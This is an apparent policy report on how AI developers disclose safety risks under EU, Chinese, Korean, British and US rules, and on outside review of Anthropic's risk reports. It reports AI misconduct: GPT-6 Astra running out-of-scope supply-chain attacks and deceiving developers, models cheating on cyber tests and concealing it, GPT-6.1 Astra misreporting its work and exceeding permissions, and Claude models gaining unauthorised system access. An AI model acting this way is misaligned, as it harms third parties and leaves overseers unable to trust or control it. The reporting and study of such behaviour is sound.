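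The date did not change. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. These rules concern particular uses of AI, so the delay does not affect the EU Model Report.

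The AI Office had already spent a year in private talks with developers about their risk management. The European Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls such talks the Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Office will use formal powers where talks are not enough. The talks may well improve companies' practices, but they give outsiders even less to examine than a confidential report does.

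The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler writes that developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. A request is not a finding that a company broke the law, though a misleading answer can lead to a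 fine.

The training-data summaries are a useful precedent. The Act requires developers to publish them without the condition attached to the EU Model Report, and the Commission supplies a template. But *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. It reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four of them a passing grade. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for the larger companies. Because leading developers were slow to meet an unconditional duty that came with a template, the conditional duty to summarise risk reports will probably need active enforcement too.

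Some developers have published versions of their safety frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices match both the EU Code and California's SB 53. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a similar purpose. Using one framework for both the EU and California saves work and makes a company's promises easier to compare between them, but it does not give the public the evidence in the EU Model Report.

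Guidance on the Code has also begun to appear. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk among oversight, day-to-day management, monitoring and assurance, and included a detailed checklist for assigning these roles. This should make the governance sections of companies' frameworks easier to compare, although it does not standardise test results. The Code's safety chapter lists what the EU Model Report must contain but has no form for it, unlike the transparency chapter, which comes with a form that companies can fill in.

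The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August, covers how developers must give access for such tests and how the Commission appoints independent experts. If the AI Office ran the same test under the same conditions on several companies' models, the results would be comparable even if the companies had written their reports differently. The Commission has not said which models or versions it will test.

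## Reporting in China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

In China, officials review chatbots before their public release, but they mainly check the content of the answers, and the regulator does not publish the results. South Korea requires developers to report to a ministry on severe risks, although this requirement may not have applied to any model when it took effect. The United Kingdom does not require such reports, but a government institute tests some frontier models and publishes results.

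### China's assessment before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

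The company applies through the CAC's provincial office, which passes the file to the national office. The file includes the company's own security assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can also question the model themselves. A company that builds its service on a model that has already passed can usually just register with the province.

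The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer that trains a very capable model but uses it only internally, or offers it only abroad, does not have to file.

The test standard is GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of political or otherwise prohibited content, including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and obscenity;
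- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of individual rights, including privacy and reputation;
- two kinds of unreliability in services that need to be especially accurate, such as medical information.

The standard developed from a technical document of February 2024, which set out the test in detail. A company had to write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and try at least 1,000 of them on the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese politics, history and culture, a limit intended to discourage companies from blocking every sensitive subject.

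A model could therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but it would be far too many for instructions for a weapon. More importantly, the test measures what a model says, not what it can do. If a question about explosives appears under terrorism, the correct answer is a refusal, so a model that could design a bomb but refuses to would be scored as correct.

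In its 2024 document, China told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but the document included no tests for these abilities. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, official guidance from September 2025, also covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it does not require companies to report on either.

One advantage of the standard over the American and European rules is that every company works from the same list of risks and the same pass marks. However, each company writes its own questions, so 93 per cent at one company may be easier to achieve than 91 per cent at another. The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes their names, the companies behind them and their filing details, but not their test results, so the public cannot compare the scores.

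### What Chinese developers publish voluntarily

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier risks. The commitments resemble those made in Seoul seven months earlier, but set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no format for reporting. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, also signed the Seoul commitments, but the Frontier Model Forum's list of published safety frameworks includes none from China.

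The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also trains models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, covers the same main dangers as Western frameworks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It uses two thresholds for each danger, a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" that marks a level of risk developers should not accept.

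The laboratory applied the framework to recent models, including some from Alibaba, DeepSeek and American companies, and published the results the same month. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and said a firm answer would need more detailed work on the threats. A yellow line is a different threshold from Anthropic's CB-1, so these results cannot be used to rank the models against Mythos 5.1.

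This kind of testing is useful for international comparison because one team ran the same tests on models from several countries. But the framework is not binding, and the developers whose models were tested have not promised to act on the results.

Companies disclose much less in their own publications, as the low scores of Alibaba and DeepSeek in the 2025 transparency index suggest. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, from May 2025, gives scores for mathematics, programming and many languages but includes no tests of help with weapons or hacking. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2, published two months later, describes automated attacks used to test whether the model would answer harmful requests, including some about chemical and biological weapons, and compares the model with others from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Like the official Chinese test, this shows whether a model refuses but not what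 it could do.

DeepSeek went further in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model along with a long safety report. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said that the filters on its own service made the model considerably safer. It acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning made such plans more workable. It also warned that others could remove the built-in protections by further training. Because DeepSeek releases the model's weights, anyone can run it on their own computers without the company's filters.

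That report came out eight months after R1 itself, so it was no help to anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch.

### South Korea's duty to report to a ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with the presidential decree that contains many of its details. Article 32 of the Act requires operators of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

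The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. There is no minimum revenue. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met these criteria. But the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI used more than 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. The ministry may have lacked confirmed figures, since xAI had not published any, or Grok 4 may not have met the extra criteria. In either case, companies could find it hard to predict whether the Act covers them, and the public could not tell whether a company that published no report had broken the law or was not covered by it.

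The Act does not require the company or the ministry to publish what the company submits under Article 32. It does require companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and to label the product's output. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must also post the main points of their risk management and user protection online, apart from trade secrets. These notices could help someone who has been refused a loan, but they would not show whether the underlying model can help with a cyberattack.

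Enforcement is lenient. The government promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least the first year (until 22 January 2027), except in serious cases such as those involving deaths. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and a company that neglects its safety duties would be fined only if it ignored an order to correct the problem. For a frontier developer, the order and the publicity around it would matter far more than the fine.

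A foreign developer with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative to handle its safety submissions if its total revenue reached 1 trillion won in the previous year, its revenue from AI services reached 10 billion won in that year, or it averaged at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months. The ministry could therefore receive a report on an American model without the Korean public seeing the report.

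Koreans can learn more about severe risks from NAVER's safety framework, published in 2024. Under it, the company evaluates its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. This schedule does not show what the evaluations found.

### British tests without a British law

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to bring in binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reported in October that the government had still not introduced a bill. The government had gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. When the chair of a parliamentary committee asked about the government's plans, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, replied that it was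 keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

British law does not specifically require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report their test results or let anyone examine a model before release. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, existing laws mostly apply once someone puts an AI system to use, so they place more responsibility on users than on developers.

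Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests models before and after release. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements. Much of its published work concerns hacking and actions that models take without authorisation.

AISI's study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows what such testing can add to a system card. AISI gave the model security work in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, to see whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra also invented false identities to deceive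 developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. The model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

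The three rates are comparable, but they do not show how often the product on sale would behave this way, because its classifiers are meant to block such attacks. AISI also says the model may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Detecting a simulation could make a model more or less likely to behave this way, so the true rate could be lower or higher.

In July, AISI published another comparison, which tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), and most did not admit it when asked. The results raise concerns about capability tests as well as honesty, since a developer that misses the cheating could report a score that overstates the model's ability.

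These two studies suggest that AISI does not always soften its findings, even though it depends on companies' goodwill. Its limited access to models is a greater weakness. AISI could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although American organisations did. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and AISI's director told Parliament that nobody outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with AISI until American officials had tested them.

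By October, the institute was testing the latest generation of models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the government did not name all of them. So if AISI publishes nothing about a model, the public often cannot tell whether the institute found no problem, is still evaluating it, chose not to publish or never had access.

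### What the Commons committee wants to change

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October. At the first hearing, described in its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee put the concerns of former OpenAI and Anthropic employees to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. The evidence also showed that the companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

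The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The missing safeguards include a legal power to get access to models, independent verification of companies' claims, and safety evidence before release. The committee praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

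The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the committee's main proposal, an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their safety claims before deployment, and independent evaluators would get meaningful access to check it. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent verification, pause risky training or testing, and delay or prohibit a release.

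This is much stricter than the rules in California and the EU, which do not require approval before release. A British regulator with these powers could refuse a release until it had seen convincing evidence.

The committee also wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. AISI would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. Companies would then report against the same thresholds, whereas they now set their own. The limits would still need definitions precise enough to test, and no government has yet published a full set.

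Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee acknowledges that they are outside British jurisdiction. Britain could still set conditions for selling a model to British customers. But a developer might then delay releasing the model there or not release it at all, especially if the White House had asked it to keep the model from foreign testers. If a model's weights were downloadable, a ban on deployment would come too late once people had copied them.

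The UK government has so far kept to the voluntary approach. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked developers to be transparent, offered them independent evaluation by AISI, and promised that AISI would publish proposed international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The statement contained no new legal duty to provide safety evidence before release.

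### What readers can learn about a foreign model

Readers in Britain and South Korea can open the system card for Mythos 5.1 as easily as Californians can. People far beyond California therefore learn about models through its law, and Koreans probably learn more about an American model that way than through their own law. Readers in China can also read the card if the website is accessible, but they have no Chinese filing or official test to compare it with, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. In all three countries, readers depend mostly on the developer's own account unless an outside tester has obtained access.

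AISI can test many of the best Chinese models without permission from the developer or either government, because their weights can be downloaded. In July it published results for GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

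AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the Chinese models were about seven months behind on this test, compared with four or five on the shorter tasks. AISI gives the longer test less weight because it used fewer scenarios and because a model may fail it through poor planning rather than weak hacking skills. The simulation had no active defenders, so success would not prove that a model could break into a well-protected network. However, AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

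Other outsiders can make their own measurements. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The difference between this gap and AISI's four months doesn't show that Z.ai had fallen behind, because Epoch used its own index of cyber ability and the two groups tested different versions of GLM.

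British readers can therefore find independent evidence on what a Chinese model can do, sometimes more than they have for a new American one. But they cannot find out which severe risks the developer itself tested for, what it told the CAC, how well the filters on its own service work, or what unreleased models it has. A closed American model may come with a 200-page card that covers many of these subjects, but readers cannot run the tests themselves.

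Governments could fill some of these gaps by sharing what they receive. A developer could describe the same model differently to EU and South Korean authorities, and nobody outside the company could notice unless the authorities compared the documents. The Commons committee wants ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on access to models and on safety assessments.

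## Models used inside the company, and outside review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, and California's transparency report and the EU Model Report are also due then. But the developer may use the model internally for important work for months before release. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Other models are never released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, named only as Model 2, which it had no plans to release.

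AI companies increasingly use their best models to write code, run experiments and generate training data. A model with unintended aims, or one an attacker had tampered with, could distort safety research, put hidden flaws into code or corrupt later models' training data, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Outsiders who see only released models can also misjudge how fast AI is improving. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the data raised the estimate of the company's pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

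### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it had not met the company's safety and alignment standards. Most of what the public knows comes from a Wall Street Journal report and from remarks by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks, but tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

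Jain also said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal's report did not name the evaluations. Readers also don't know how much worse the model did or what the pass marks were. OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for the model, and SB 53 did not require a transparency report because the model was not released.

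OpenAI made only a few public remarks about the later model, which it did not consider safe enough to sell. It published far more detailed evidence about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which it did consider safe enough. Two days before releasing Astra, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On release day it published a *Safety overview* (2026) and a full system card.

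The missing results would have been unusually informative. Reviewers of system cards often complain that companies don't say what result would change their decision. Here, some results led OpenAI to shelve a model, and publishing them would have shown what it considers unacceptable in practice. The argument against requiring publication is that shelving the model was costly and responsible, and a company that expected bad publicity from every failed test might test less thoroughly. Publishing a short account some months later, with the names of the tests and the scores, would reduce that problem.

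It is also unclear from the news reports whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether the company built on it for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released seven weeks later. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, so a model that misses that bar might still be acceptable for internal use.

### A list of what companies should disclose

Charnock and colleagues, at the Berkeley research programme MATS, wrote their paper to answer questions like these. Earlier writers had usually defined an internal deployment as the use of a model that only its developer can access. Charnock and colleagues instead count the use of any model for "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. A model sold to the public still counts if the company uses it to build the next one. This makes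 sense because the danger comes from what the model can affect inside the company, and releasing it does not remove that danger.

They suggest disclosures on four subjects and consider what might go wrong with each:

| Subject | Examples of disclosures | Risks of disclosing them | Details that could stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; the share of internal computing they use | Competitors learn about research strategy and may speed up their own work | Exact computing figures; for a short time, which family a model belongs to |
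| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Competitors learn about working methods; the company faces criticism for weak oversight | Where models are used in training, and how much autonomy they have |
| Mitigations | Safeguards; how the company tested them; scores on alignment tests | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the safeguards | How particular safeguards work |
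| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; responses to worrying behaviour | Embarrassment; other companies use a competitor's weak practices to excuse their own | Which employees have access; details of audits |

The public would generally get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. Companies already publish some such information. Anthropic has said its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, and that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before using the model widely inside the company. OpenAI has said its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. These disclosures don't seem to have harmed the companies much.

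The hardest item to publish may be how a company allocates its computing. If a company revealed that it had moved a large share to internal models, outsiders would learn that it was automating more of its research, but competitors might respond by doing the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rough or rescaled figure, or sharing the number only in confidence. For mitigations, they distinguish methods that shape a model's behaviour, which are usually safe to describe, from safeguards that catch bad behaviour, which an attacker could study.

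They choose four priorities for companies that will not disclose everything: which worrying behaviours the company looks for and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what mitigations are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They choose these because they think the benefits are large and the burden small. But in an appendix they concede that the last figure could reveal gaps in oversight and might belong in a private report. The public would then lose one of the few items on the list that are easy to compare between companies.

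Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a new chapter in each system card. A card might cover how internal models helped build the product on sale, but leave out other research the company was doing with them. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. If little has changed, the company could mostly confirm its previous report.

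### What California and the EU ask about internal use

The legal duties already in place cover parts of this list:

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Charnock and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | By the time a model goes on the market, with later updates | Every 90 days, or after a significant change |
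| Models | Frontier models that the company uses internally | Models on the EU market | Any model that does privileged work |
| Content | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | How the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models | Capabilities, usage, mitigations and governance |
| Reader | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | The public, with details for regulators and evaluators |

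California's schedule suits internal models better than the EU Code's, because a summary does not have to wait for a release, but the EU Code is more specific about what the company must describe. Suppose a company uses a new model to write training code for six months and then decides not to sell the model. California should receive a summary of any assessment of the model's catastrophic risk during that time, but SB 53 does not require the summary to explain what work the model did. The AI Office would ask about that work only if the model went on the market.

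SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the summaries have to cover. OpenAI's main stated concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra were that it exceeded its permissions and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. Both could contribute to a catastrophe, but if OpenAI had judged that they posed no foreseeable risk of one, its summary could have been very short.

New York's RAISE Act will also require confidential quarterly summaries. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company could publish redacted versions of its state summaries with little effort. Officials could also use their list as a set of questions to ask until there is a harmonised standard for internal-use reports.

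California can also fine developers for breaking their safety frameworks when they use models internally, but only if the frameworks make firm promises about that use. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

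### What Anthropic argues in its risk report

Anthropic's risk report is the closest thing to the separate periodic report that Charnock and colleagues want. It began as a trial in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, along with one review from within Anthropic and another by METR. They judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. In early 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy to include a report on overall risk every three to six months. These reports were meant to be candid, including about dangers that competitors' models also pose. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review.

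The August 2026 report covers three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings deals mainly with two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic builds its case from a series of claims, and a summary of the main ones shows what an outside reviewer has to check:

- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities".
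- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts has a low expected harm.
- If a model did have one of these problems, Anthropic's mitigations would probably prevent a catastrophe.

For the third claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It is less confident about the last claim if misalignment affects everything a model does, and considers its mitigations only "somewhat likely" to work in that case. It also lists reasons the whole argument could fail. For example, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, models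 may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and may behave differently when they do.

Unlike a rating alone, this shows readers that a conclusion of low risk depends on several separate judgments, and they can disagree with one of them. But they read a redacted version, so they cannot always examine the evidence for each judgment.

### What METR concluded from the unredacted report

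METR read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

That reason may be sound for the models of July 2026 but will weaken as models improve. If good alignment training were the main reason for low risk, the conclusion might still hold as models became more capable.

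Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. These criticisms are consistent with their agreement on the overall risk, because a reviewer can think a model is probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and also think nobody has shown what its aims are.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who carefully read only the redacted report could therefore have reached a more favourable view than someone who read all of it. Companies usually justify redactions by saying that the missing details are sensitive. These details may have been sensitive, but they also changed how strong the evidence looked, and only a reader with both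 versions could know that.

METR disclosed that its review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and did not alter any conclusion.

In May, METR (2026) had already reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's case, the section on automated research in the February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone,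 but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In both cases, saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but misleading. An outside review is much more useful if the reviewer explains whether they accept the company's argument or only its conclusion.

### How much a redaction can hide

METR published two more documents on 5 November, after getting much better access. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In one of the documents, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated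 research.

This review also shows how the public and private versions of a report can differ without either being false. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

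The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter when the measurements are so uncertain. METR later estimated that the company's pace was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording made the company seem clearly below a level it might already have reached.

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators and others can later hold their written reports against them. Comparing the two versions partly supports this argument, because the private report did provide a record. But METR could raise its objection only because it was allowed to read that report and not just the public sentence.

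The other November document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since faster AI research elsewhere is one of the risks under discussion, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because the same information is commercially valuable.

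METR handled the redactions well. Its agreement allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check the conclusion, but they know roughly how much of it they must take on trust. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid AI progress who thought the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

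The amount of redaction is a poor guide to openness, because a reviewer with little access has little confidential information to reveal. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which relied on a single internal document, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, for which METR had seen much more. Reviewers should therefore disclose both what they saw and what the company made them remove. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covered the redactions in an earlier report, and found that the evidence was generally clearly represented.

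### Access that depends on the company

According to Mother Jones, Anthropic says that six people from METR are getting "employee-like" access to its offices and research staff. Better access should make reviews more informative, but the magazine reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Companies still decide how much access to give reviewers. Starting in 2028, Illinois's procedural audits will give auditors a legal right to see unredacted documents.

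These concerns are reasonable, although METR's published criticisms suggest that it does not simply endorse Anthropic's reports. The greater problem may be that another company can refuse the same access or choose a less demanding reviewer, which would leave the public without a comparable account of its internal models.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer has written anything, because preparing evidence for the reviewer can expose omissions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports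 that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The first disclosure was incomplete even though Anthropic seems to have been trying to be open.

Comparing companies requires an outsider with access to several of them. In a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR stated that it had left out no redacted information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The pilot allows better comparisons than separate accounts from the four companies would, because one group examined the same kind of risk over the same four weeks. But all four companies took part voluntarily, and the pilot ended before Anthropic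 had built some of the models in its August report.

### When a company discloses its own training errors

Some of the most useful disclosures are about mitigations that failed. Suppose a developer wants to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, but accidentally applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, so the model becomes harder to check if it learns to leave things out.

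The penalty would probably lead the model to discuss fewer shortcuts openly, but the model might still take just as many, or more, without mentioning them. A drop in openly discussed shortcuts would therefore not be enough to show that the penalty had worked. Many researchers advise against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning for this reason.

If the developer published figures for both kinds of shortcut, readers could see that the apparent improvement was misleading, and other developers would have a reason to check whether they had made the same mistake. Readers would learn almost nothing from a card that only listed "training to discourage shortcuts" among the model's mitigations.

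Anthropic admitted in its August report that grading had influenced its models' written reasoning and that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Mowshowitz discusses both training errors in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Next Web considers the report's most serious admission to be that for 11 months, until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations with its models.

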